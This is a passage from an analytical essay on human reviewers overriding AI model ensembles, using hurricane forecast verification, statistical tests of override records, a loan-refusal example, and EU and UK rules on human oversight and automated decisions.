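Cangialosi and colleagues report the objection that forecasters should have to beat a model consensus instead of these baselines. They reply that CLIPER5 tracks how difficult a season is. Between 1990 and 2009, its errors accounted for 67% of the year-to-year variation in official track errors at 24 hours, but only 23% at 120 hours. This is a good reason to use CLIPER5 for comparing seasons, but it doesn't answer the objection, because the 72% includes everything the models contribute. To measure what the forecasters add, one has to replace $e_b$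 with the consensus.

The long-term trend can't separate the two contributions either. Official track errors for one to three days ahead have fallen by about 75% over the past couple of decades. In *What the Models Do and What they Don't Do*, Cangialosi credits advances in technology and science for most of the improvement.

### Forecasters against the models in 2025

The next table gives average track errors in the Atlantic, in nautical miles. Each row covers only forecasts for which all the models were available, so the official errors differ slightly from those above. The DeepMind column is the average of 50 runs of one AI model.

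| Hours ahead | Official | DeepMind | HCCA | TVCA | Forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 20.4 | 19.6 | 20.5 | 23.0 | 193 |
| 24 | 31.1 | 26.4 | 31.3 | 36.2 | 170 |
| 48 | 49.2 | 41.4 | 52.5 | 60.1 | 135 |
| 72 | 81.4 | 66.5 | 87.4 | 98.8 | 103 |
| 96 | 113.9 | 111.7 | 118.4 | 139.6 | 78 |
| 120 | 168.5 | 173.1 | 162.4 | 189.7 | 59 |

The official forecasts beat the main consensus aids at every range except 120 hours, where HCCA did better. With HCCA as the baseline, their skill at 48 hours was 6.3%, much lower than the 72% figure. DeepMind's errors were 15% to 18% smaller than the official forecast's from 24 to 72 hours, so Cangialosi and colleagues understate its lead when they describe it as "slightly" better from 12 to 72 hours. Its lead shrank to 2% at 96 hours, and at 120 hours it did worse than the official forecast.

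The forecasters' lead over the consensus aids doesn't measure the value of human judgment alone, because in 2025 the forecasters could see DeepMind's output, which the aids didn't include. eNCA's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026) quotes the centre's operations chief, Dan Brown, as saying that some of the aids began including DeepMind's output only in 2026.

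The point midway between two forecasts can't be further from the storm than the average of their errors. With the same information, someone who always placed the storm halfway between HCCA and DeepMind would therefore have been off by at most 47.0 nautical miles on average at 48 hours, compared with 49.2 for the official forecast. The midpoint would also have beaten the official forecast at every other range except 96 hours, where this calculation is inconclusive.

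This has the benefit of hindsight, because nobody knew at the start of the season how good DeepMind would be. Recognising a good model early is also a form of judgment. The GFS performed very badly that year, with an average error of 362 nautical miles at 120 hours. In Local 10's *This hurricane season two forecast models stand out* (2025), the hurricane specialist Michael Lowry argues that forecasters protected the official forecast by giving the GFS less weight and using DeepMind. If so, they did something valuable that the aids could not yet do, but they may not be able to repeat it now that some aids include DeepMind.

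Over the 2023 to 2025 seasons, the official Atlantic track forecasts had about the same skill as the best consensus aids, so it is hard to show from average accuracy alone that the adjustments help.

### Strength, sudden strengthening and steadiness

Forecasters did relatively better at predicting how strong storms would become. In the Atlantic in 2025, their average error at 48 hours was 13.1 knots, compared with 12.3 for DeepMind, 14.9 for HCCA and 15.0 for the simple average of intensity models. The official forecasts beat every model at 12 and 96 hours.

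Their advantage was clearest when storms strengthened very quickly. Rapid intensification means that a storm's maximum wind rises by at least 30 knots within 24 hours. In Atlantic cases from 2023 to 2025 where this was happening or forecast, the official errors were lower than the models' at nearly every range. The official forecasts also had a higher critical success index, which ignores the easy cases where nobody expected rapid intensification and none occurred:

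$$\text{CSI} = \frac{\text{hits}}{\text{hits} + \text{misses} + \text{false alarms}}$$

This comparison covered only storms that intensified rapidly at some point. It leaves out false alarms for storms that never did, which favours whoever predicts rapid intensification more readily. In the eastern Pacific, some of the consensus aids also had lower errors than the forecasters beyond 36 hours. Still, forecasters plausibly do well here because they have information that the models lack or haven't yet taken in. Brown points out that specialists use live aircraft and satellite data to work out a storm's current structure.

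Forecasters also keep the forecast steady. For 96 and 120 hours ahead, the official Atlantic forecasts from 2023 to 2025 were about as accurate as TVCA but changed less from one cycle to the next. Steadiness matters to people deciding whether to evacuate a city, who can't change their decision every six hours. Local 10 reports that the centre knowingly gives up some accuracy for steadiness by waiting to see whether a shift in the models lasts before following it.

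Hurricane Lowell, which passed close to Hawaii in September 2026, illustrates the trade-off between accuracy and stability. DeepMind's forecasts had the lowest track errors but jumped around, while the official track moved gradually east. James Franklin, a former branch chief at the centre, thought that the official forecast had settled on the right track sooner. Average error alone doesn't measure this stability. If reviewers of an ensemble are supposed to keep its advice stable, the operator needs to measure stability separately, for example by recording how often the final output changes when the facts haven't.

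### Early results from 2026

The preliminary track results for 2026 are less favourable to the forecasters. Up to 6 September, DeepMind's track errors across the Atlantic and Pacific were as much as 30% smaller than those of the official forecasts at five days. Lowry (2026) reports in *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* that DeepMind was still ahead in mid-October.

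The forecasts were closer on strength. In early September, DeepMind was level with the official forecast, and HCCA was ahead of both. The centre doesn't list DeepMind among HCCA's members. When Hurricane Isaias hit Florida in October, DeepMind predicted its path best, but the centre's director told Meszaros (*How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*, 2026) that the official forecast predicted its strength better.

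NOAA's *Hurricane season wrap-up* (2026) reports ten named storms and only one hurricane in the Atlantic. That is little evidence for the year, so the results depend heavily on the much busier Pacific. The centre published its 2025 verification in March 2026, and the final figures for 2026 will probably take as long. The most useful comparison will be between the official forecast and the averages that now include DeepMind, because both will have been based on more nearly the same information.

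### Testing a small record

Few organisations have thousands of scored forecasts. With a small record, an apparent gain may be luck. McNemar's test, a standard method for comparing two sets of answers to the same questions, uses only the R rescues and D regressions. If overriding had no net effect, each of these cases would be equally likely to be either, like a coin toss. The difference R − D would then average zero, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{R+D}$. Dividing one by the other and squaring gives

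$$\chi^2 = \frac{(R-D)^2}{R+D}$$

By chance alone, the statistic exceeds 3.84 about 5% of the time. With 35 rescues and 15 regressions, it is 20² / 50 = 8, and a value at least that high would occur by chance only about once in 200 times. This is strong evidence of a gain, but the size of the gain is still uncertain, with a 95% interval from about 0.6 to 3.4 percentage points.

Suppose the operator had looked after only 200 questions and found 7 rescues and 3 regressions. Accuracy has again risen by two points, and the proportion of rescues is the same, but the statistic is only 4² / 10 = 1.6. With so few cases, it is better to calculate the probability directly. Ten coin tosses split 7–3 or more unevenly about 34% of the time, so this record is not evidence that overriding improves accuracy or that it fails to. If the true proportion of rescues is 70%, an operator needs about 50 rescues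 and regressions in total for an 80% chance of passing the test.

The same test gives 18.8 for the classifier described earlier, which made 39 right and 9 wrong changes to split votes, although its developers had tuned it on the same data. The test gives only 1.9 for the 16 overrides in the psychology competition, which included 9 rescues and 4 regressions.

McNemar's test assumes that the cases are independent. If 20 of the 35 rescues corrected the same misreading of the same standard lease, they are roughly one independent case. Counting them once leaves 16 rescues against 15 regressions, which is no evidence of a gain. Hurricane forecasts are not independent either, because successive forecasts for one storm tend to be wrong in the same way. The 59 five-day forecasts in the table come from about a dozen storms at most, so HCCA's lead of six nautical miles may be due to chance.

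An operator should also decide in advance when to run the test. Someone who checks every week and stops at the first value above 3.84 will find a false gain much more than 5% of the time. The test also gives every error the same weight, so for a record like that of the river temperatures, the operator should add up the losses from the errors instead.

### Comparing with the best single member

A reviewer can improve the combined output and still leave the system less accurate than one of its members. Suppose overriding raises an ensemble's accuracy from 90% to 92%, but one member alone gets 93%. The operator can compare the final outputs with that member's answers using McNemar's test, which counts only the questions where exactly one of them is right. If the final output alone is right on 30 questions and the member alone on 40, the statistic is 1.4. That is too small to show which is more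 accurate, but using the member alone certainly costs less.

The operator has to use earlier cases to choose which member to compare the reviewer with, because the member that scores highest on the cases being measured is partly lucky. If five members are all 90% accurate and make independent errors on 1,000 questions, the best of them will score about 91.1% on average. Comparing the reviewer with that score makes the standard about one percentage point too high.

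This is a practical problem in hurricane forecasting, where the best model for five-day Atlantic tracks often changed from season to season between 2001 and 2025, according to Cangialosi's slides. For most of that time, relying on the previous season's best model would have been risky. DeepMind's model may have changed this. A forecaster who chose it for tracks because of its 2025 results would have beaten the official forecast for most of the 2026 season, and that comparison doesn't depend on hindsight. For storm strength, the same choice would have been no better than the official forecast and worse than HCCA.

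### Outcomes nobody sees

Unlike most reviewers, hurricane forecasters can score every forecast, including the model forecasts they didn't follow, because the forecast doesn't affect the storm's path. In many other settings, the decision determines whether anyone learns the right answer. A lender that refuses a loan, for example, never learns whether the applicant would have repaid it.

Suppose an ensemble recommends which applicants should get loans, and a loan officer makes 100 overrides.

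| Combined output | Final output | Cases | What the lender learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | Lend | 50 | 40 repay and 10 default |
| Lend | Refuse | 50 | Nothing |

The visible cases contain 40 rescues and 10 regressions, and McNemar's statistic is high, at 18. But if 40 of the 50 refused applicants would have repaid, the refusals added 40 regressions and 10 rescues, which cancels the gain. Without further assumptions, the lender knows only that the number of rescues minus the number of regressions, across all the overrides, is between −20 and 80.

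Reporting that range is the most honest response, but the range is often too wide to act on. To narrow it, the lender could grant small loans to a random sample of the applicants whom the officer wanted to refuse, accepting that some will default. Where cases are assigned to reviewers at random, an analyst can instead compare strict reviewers with lenient ones, as the bail study did, but this takes a very large number of cases. In medicine, where it may be unacceptable to follow an answer that the reviewer rejected, independent experts could judge the case without knowing which answer came from the models. Their verdict is still an opinion, though, and they may make the same mistakes as the reviewer.

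Outcomes can also be missing because nobody has checked them. The effect on accuracy depends only on the cases that the reviewer changed, so in the example of 1,000 questions, an operator can measure it by finding the correct answers for those 60 cases. Measuring the catch rate also requires the correct answers for the other 940, or at least for a random sample of them.

### Retraining models on overrides

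A log of overrides pairs the model's answer with a person's correction, so it can serve as training data, but treating every correction as right is risky. In the example, 25 of the 60 overrides ended in a wrong answer, so 42% of the corrections would teach the models something false. Adding the 940 accepted outputs as examples of right answers would introduce another 55 errors that the reviewer missed.

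Retraining can also hide the damage it does. Models that have learned a reviewer's habits will agree with that reviewer more often, so the override rate will fall. This looks like progress even if the models have only learned to make the reviewer's mistakes. If the operator trains every model on the same log, the models will also tend to make those mistakes together, and a rule that escalates disagreements between models will stop finding them. The reviewer is then a poor check on the models, because they learned these mistakes from the reviewer's own decisions.

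Hurricane models avoid this problem because they learn from what storms did, which doesn't depend on whether the official forecast was right. DeepMind's model was trained on past weather and records of past storms, and HCCA corrects its member models according to their past performance.

Other operators can follow the same principle by training only on cases with a confirmed answer. Regressions, where the models were right and the reviewer was wrong, then become useful training cases too. But in lending, only people who received loans would have confirmed outcomes, so a model trained on them may be inaccurate for other applicants. The operator therefore also needs to test the retrained ensemble on cases with known outcomes that were not used in training. If the ensemble agrees with the reviewer more often on those cases but is no more accurate, it has learned only the reviewer's opinions.

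## Who is responsible for the final output

An operator with a good record of each case can work out who could have prevented a harmful output. Suppose a bank refuses a loan to an applicant who would have repaid it. The applicant's credit file includes a default by someone else with the same name. A scoring company gives the file to three models from different developers and averages their scores. Two models count the default as the applicant's and give 30 and 33 out of 100. The third detects that the dates of birth differ and gives 72. The average is 45, below the bank's pass mark of 50, so the combined output is a refusal.

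The bank has hired an outsourcing firm to review the outputs. The firm's reviewer sees only the score and the recommendation, has two minutes for each case and accepts the refusal.

Suppose instead that all three models notice the mismatch and the combined output is an approval. This time the reviewer can open the credit file. The reviewer sees the default and changes the approval to a refusal without comparing the dates of birth. The applicant suffers the same harm, but in this case the reviewer had the information needed to prevent it.

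| Party | Reviewer accepts a wrong refusal | Reviewer replaces a right approval |
|---|---|---|
| Model developers | Two could have made their models better at checking identities | Nothing, since their models were right |
| Scoring company | Could have passed on the third model's warning | Could have explained why the default didn't count |
| Bank | Could have shown the reviewer the credit file | Could have required a second opinion |
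| Outsourcing firm | Could have allowed more time | Could have trained the reviewer to check identities |
| Reviewer | Could have declined to decide on a score alone | Could have compared the dates of birth |

In the first case, the reviewer was the last person who could have stopped the refusal but had the least information. One model had detected the error, but averaging removed its warning. The scoring company chose to average the outputs, and the bank chose to show the reviewer only the result, so those two companies bear most of the responsibility. The developers of the two mistaken models can fairly reply that all models make such mistakes and that a company combining several models should plan for them. If all three models had made the mistake, the scoring company would have had no warning to pass on, and only someone who checked the file could have caught the error.

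The second refusal is much more the reviewer's fault, because the models were right and the evidence was in the file. But the bank gave one person the power to overturn approvals. If its records showed that these overrides mostly replaced correct decisions with wrong ones, it should have withdrawn that power. If it kept no records, it couldn't know whether the power did more good than harm.

A reviewer who is able to prevent harm is not necessarily legally responsible for it. The EU and UK oversight rules place duties on organisations, not on individual reviewers. An employer or professional body may still discipline a reviewer, and a court may have to decide who compensates the applicant.

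### What the EU's AI Act requires

The AI Act gives different duties to a system's provider and its deployer. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name, according to the definition that accompanies *Article 26* on artificialintelligenceact.eu. A deployer uses the system in its work. In the example, the scoring company is the provider and the bank is the deployer. A bank that built its own ensemble would probably be both.

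The oversight rules cover systems that the Act classifies as high-risk, including those for hiring and credit assessment. They would not normally apply to an editor who uses several models to research insurance.

The provider's duties are in the European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the text as amended in July 2026. People must be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively while it is in use. The provider has to supply it in a way that enables those in charge of oversight to:

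- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies
- remain aware that people tend to rely too much on automated outputs
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or to "disregard, override or reverse" its output
- halt the system in a safe state, with a stop button or a similar procedure

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires more than an override button, but the provider has to enable human oversight only "as appropriate and proportionate", which leaves a lot open to interpretation. The article doesn't generally require a person to approve each output, and it sets no minimum share of errors for reviewers to catch. Its provision on over-reliance is especially modest because it only covers awareness of the bias, and people who know about a bias may still have it.

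If an ensemble with a review queue releases waiting cases by default, faulty outputs may still go out after someone stops the models during a malfunction. To bring the system to a safe state, the stop function would have to cover the queue as well.

Article 14 is strictest about remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a street camera with a watchlist. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule doesn't apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate.

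Requiring two people to confirm a match stops more false matches but also rejects more true ones. Suppose each person confirms 30% of false matches and rejects 10% of true ones. If their errors are independent, the pair confirms 9% of false matches and rejects 19% of true ones. But the same blurred photograph could mislead both people, so the pair would probably confirm more than 9% of false matches.

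The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the deployer's duties. The bank would have to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It would still have this duty if it hired an outsourcing firm, because the duty falls on the deployer. The bank would also have to tell applicants that it uses a high-risk system to make or help make decisions about them. If it had reason to think that using the system as instructed posed a risk, it would have to inform the provider and the authorities and suspend the system's use.

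The deployer must keep the automatic logs it controls for at least six months, which may be too short to find out whether a borrower defaults. The duty covers only what the system logs automatically, which may not include the reviewer's reasons. In the loan example, the bank's logs might begin with the combined score of 45, in which case the third model's warning would be in the scoring company's records or not recorded at all.

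None of these duties applies yet. Credit scoring systems were due to comply from 2 August 2026, but National Law Review reports that an amendment postponing this took effect six days earlier. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for those in regulated products, such as medical devices. The amendment's preamble cites delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national bodies to check compliance (*Digital Omnibus on AI*, European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026).

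### When a score counts as the decision

Another EU law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), already applies to the loan. Article 22 restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. One of the regulation's examples is the refusal of an online credit application.

Rijo (2026) writes in *Explaining automated decision-making* that an organisation may make a solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects only if it is necessary for a contract, if a law authorises it or if the person explicitly consents. Where the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. European data protection authorities have held since 2017 that Article 22 of the GDPR still applies to a decision that receives only a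 token human review.

In the loan example, one company produces the score and another decides on the loan. The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) considered this arrangement in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), better known as the SCHUFA judgment. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to meet their payments and passes the result to banks. On one reading of Article 22, only the bank makes a decision, and SCHUFA helps to prepare it.

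The Court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it to establish, carry out or end a contract. In the case before the Court, a low score led the bank to refuse the loan "in almost all cases". Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the Court's reasoning that treating the score as mere preparation would risk circumventing Article 22 and leave a gap in legal protection.

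The scoring company in the example therefore could not avoid Article 22 by pointing out that the bank makes the final decision. But someone would first have to prove how strongly the bank relies on the score. Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal commentary site, notes that the Court based its answer on the German court's description of how lenders used SCHUFA's scores.

The SCHUFA case concerned a single score, so applying it to an ensemble is an extrapolation. The combined score is the obvious candidate for the decision, since the bank receives that score. A single member's score might also count as the decision if its weight exceeded all the others' combined, because it would then determine every vote.

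The people affected also have a right to meaningful information about the logic of an automated decision. Rijo reports that the Court ruled in 2025 that organisations must explain the procedure and principles they actually applied. They can't refuse by claiming a trade secret, and must instead submit that claim to the authority or court. An average of three scores is easy to explain, but if a chairman model had written a synthesis instead, the bank might not know why the model had left out the warning about the date of birth.

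In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824.99 million for breaking these rules in automated decisions about drivers between 2018 and 2022. According to *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, a summary from the board that coordinates Europe's data protection authorities (the EDPB), Uber's systems automatically suspended drivers over suspected fraud or low customer ratings. Persistently low ratings led to permanent deactivation.

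The CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), from the French authority that received the drivers' complaints, describes a "complete absence of human intervention" in these decisions. Uber has appealed. Sterling's *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* reports that a spokesperson told Reuters the company's policies include human reviews. A policy doesn't prove that a person reviewed a particular driver's case before the suspension, which is one reason to log each review. The case did not involve an ensemble, and it offers little guidance on how much human involvement is enough, because the regulator found none.

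### The UK's test of meaningful involvement

The UK has used a different test since 5 February 2026, when section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced the UK's version of Article 22. A decision is now solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying the test must consider how far the decision relies on profiling, which means automatically evaluating a person's characteristics or behaviour.

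UK organisations may make most significant decisions automatically, though stricter limits apply when they use sensitive data such as health records. But they must tell the person affected about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and get a human to intervene.

The Act requires human involvement to be meaningful for a bank or an employer, but it sets a lower standard for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process gives nobody "an opportunity" to accept, reject or influence them. A reviewer who had a reject button but never looked at the cases would probably meet that standard.

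Parliament left that word undefined, although ministers can make regulations about what counts. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), then the UK's data protection regulator, proposed criteria in draft guidance dated 31 March 2026, the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). The reviewer should:

- assess the decision before it takes effect, while it can still change
- have the discretion and authority to alter it
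- have the training to understand the system's logic, limitations and risks
- take the relevant data into account

The ICO wants the reviewer to apply these criteria to every decision. Designing the system doesn't count as involvement in its later decisions, and occasional spot checks aren't enough.

This greatly affects ensembles that escalate only some of their outputs. If a reviewer checks 60 of a bank's 1,000 loan decisions, the other 940 are solely automated under the draft guidance. So are any that the system releases because the reviewer ran out of time. The bank can apply the legal safeguards instead of reviewing them all. That may be the better choice where the ensemble is much more accurate than its reviewers, since reviewing every case could add more regressions than rescues.

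The March draft appears to be the latest version. The consultation closed on 29 May (Digital Policy Alert, *Information Commissioner's Office closes consultation on guidance on automated decision-making including profiling*, 2026). The Information Commission replaced the ICO on 30 September. On 13 November, it still called its guidance on automated decisions "forthcoming" in *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a report on online advertising. The report also says an organisation can't transfer its responsibility by having an AI agent do the work.

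### A reviewer who sees only a combined score

In the first loan case, the reviewer sees the number 45 and the word "refuse". Under the UK test, the refusal is almost certainly automated. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, part of the regulator's study of recruitment tools, gives the closest official example. A hiring manager sees an overall rating of red, amber or green for each candidate and can also read the candidate's answers. The manager concentrates on the green candidates and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them.

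The ICO considers those rejections solely automated, even though a person clicked the button. The loan reviewer has less claim to be involved than the hiring manager, who could at least have read the answers. Such arrangements seem to be common. Most employers in the ICO's study believed their tools only supported decisions, but the ICO saw evidence that they were using the tools to make decisions without meaningful human involvement.

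UK courts don't have to follow the SCHUFA judgment, which came after Brexit, but in the EU the judgment makes it important how often a low score leads to a refusal. An operator can't tell this from the overall override rate. Suppose the system passes 700 of 1,000 applicants and fails 300, and the reviewer overrides 30 of the approvals and none of the refusals. The override rate is 3%, but every applicant with a low score has been refused.

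A bank could object that its reviewer examines each file carefully and agrees with the refusals. Override rates alone can't show whether this is true, so the bank would need other evidence, such as how often the reviewer catches planted errors or judgments the reviewer recorded before seeing the score. It is unclear whether a court would accept that evidence, since the SCHUFA judgment did not address the point.

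Once Article 14 of the AI Act applies, the power to override the score would not make up for a reviewer's inability to interpret it. An average hides whether the models disagreed, and Article 14 doesn't specifically require the provider to show each model's answer. The used-car experiment described earlier also suggests that just showing more verdicts wouldn't help people correct wrong ones. The loan reviewer needed only to be told that one model had attributed the default to someone else, and to have access to the file to check it.

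### The dispute over nominal oversight

An organisation has an incentive to describe its reviewer's involvement as meaningful. Under UK law, the specific rights to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the decision apply only if the decision is solely automated. If the bank wrongly classifies its reviewer's clicks as human decisions, the applicant may lose those safeguards in practice without getting a real review.

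The reviewer may also take the blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named this problem in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. She argues that when an automated system fails, the nearest human operator may absorb the blame despite having had limited control, which protects the technology and the companies behind it.

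One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve had stuck open, but a light in the control room suggested it was closed, because the light showed only the signal the valve had received and not its actual position. Much of the blame still fell on the operators. The first loan reviewer was in a similar position, because the screen showed an average and not the disagreement behind it.

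In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveys 41 policies and argues that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight expected of them. In Green's view, requiring it anyway makes flawed algorithms look safe and shifts responsibility from the agencies that adopt them to front-line staff. Green proposes that agencies should have to justify using an algorithm at all and provide evidence that their form of oversight works, and that the public should be able to review both before an agency goes ahead.

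Some of the evidence on how often people catch errors supports Green, particularly the finding that coding testers let most of the planted dangerous commands through. But oversight sometimes works. In Dane County, judges who could override the bail program made fewer errors than the program would have made alone.

Defenders of human oversight answer that without a reviewer, the people affected would have nobody to appeal to. Rijo similarly describes the purpose of Article 22 as keeping a human answerable for outcomes that change lives. Defenders accept that this requires a named person with authority, time and information. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, argues that a deployer can prove oversight with a named reviewer, a defined authority to decide, a trigger for intervening, an escalation route and a record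 of what happened, but not with an organisational chart.

The defenders' argument is most convincing for appeals. The loan applicant knows their date of birth and could clear up the mistake in one phone call if the person who answered had the power to correct it. That person would have information the first reviewer lacked. Wrong decisions are also probably more common among appeals than among all decisions, so an override is more likely to be right.

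However, appeals help only people who know about the decision and have time to challenge it, and someone who wrongly receives a loan has no reason to appeal. Uber's drivers lost income while they were suspended, and a later reversal would not by itself have restored it. The case for review before release is stronger when a wrong decision does immediate harm, provided that the reviewer can find the errors.

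### Interface facts that show who had control

Whether a reviewer had real or only nominal control depends largely on facts that an investigator can check, most importantly what the reviewer could see. If the first loan reviewer had been able to open the credit file and read the third model's warning, much of the responsibility would have moved from the scoring company and the bank to the reviewer.

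A reviewer's authority depends on the controls as well as the job description. The reviewer may have the formal power to override the output but need a supervisor's signature each time, while accepting it takes one click. If the employer also counts overrides against a productivity target, the reviewer has less freedom than the policy implies.

The investigator should then compare the time available with the time the task needs. Two minutes might be enough to compare two dates of birth but not to read a long file.

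A reviewer also needs a way to say "I can't tell". Otherwise, they have to accept or reject a case they can't assess, and the record shows a decision that looks deliberate. A log entry with only the reviewer's name and the word "accepted" can itself create a crumple zone, because later readers see the approval but can't tell what information was missing from the reviewer's screen. Recording what the screen showed protects reviewers from blame for overlooking information they never had.

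These facts can show that a reviewer had no realistic chance of catching an error, but not how often reviewers succeed when they have a fair chance. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes possible tests for the AI Act, from simple checklists to expensive experiments that measure whether oversight works. A checklist is worth doing first, because if it shows that reviewers can't open the file, the operator doesn't need an experiment to know that they will miss a wrong date of birth.

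If the interface passes the checklist, an investigator can give other reviewers with similar training the same case, on the same screen and with the same time limit. Aviation safety specialists call this a substitution test. As with planted errors, the investigator should mix the case in with ordinary ones. If nine out of ten reviewers also accept the wrong refusal, the bank needs to change the process, because disciplining the original reviewer would leave the cause in place. If nine out of ten catch the error, it is fairer to ask why the original reviewer missed it.
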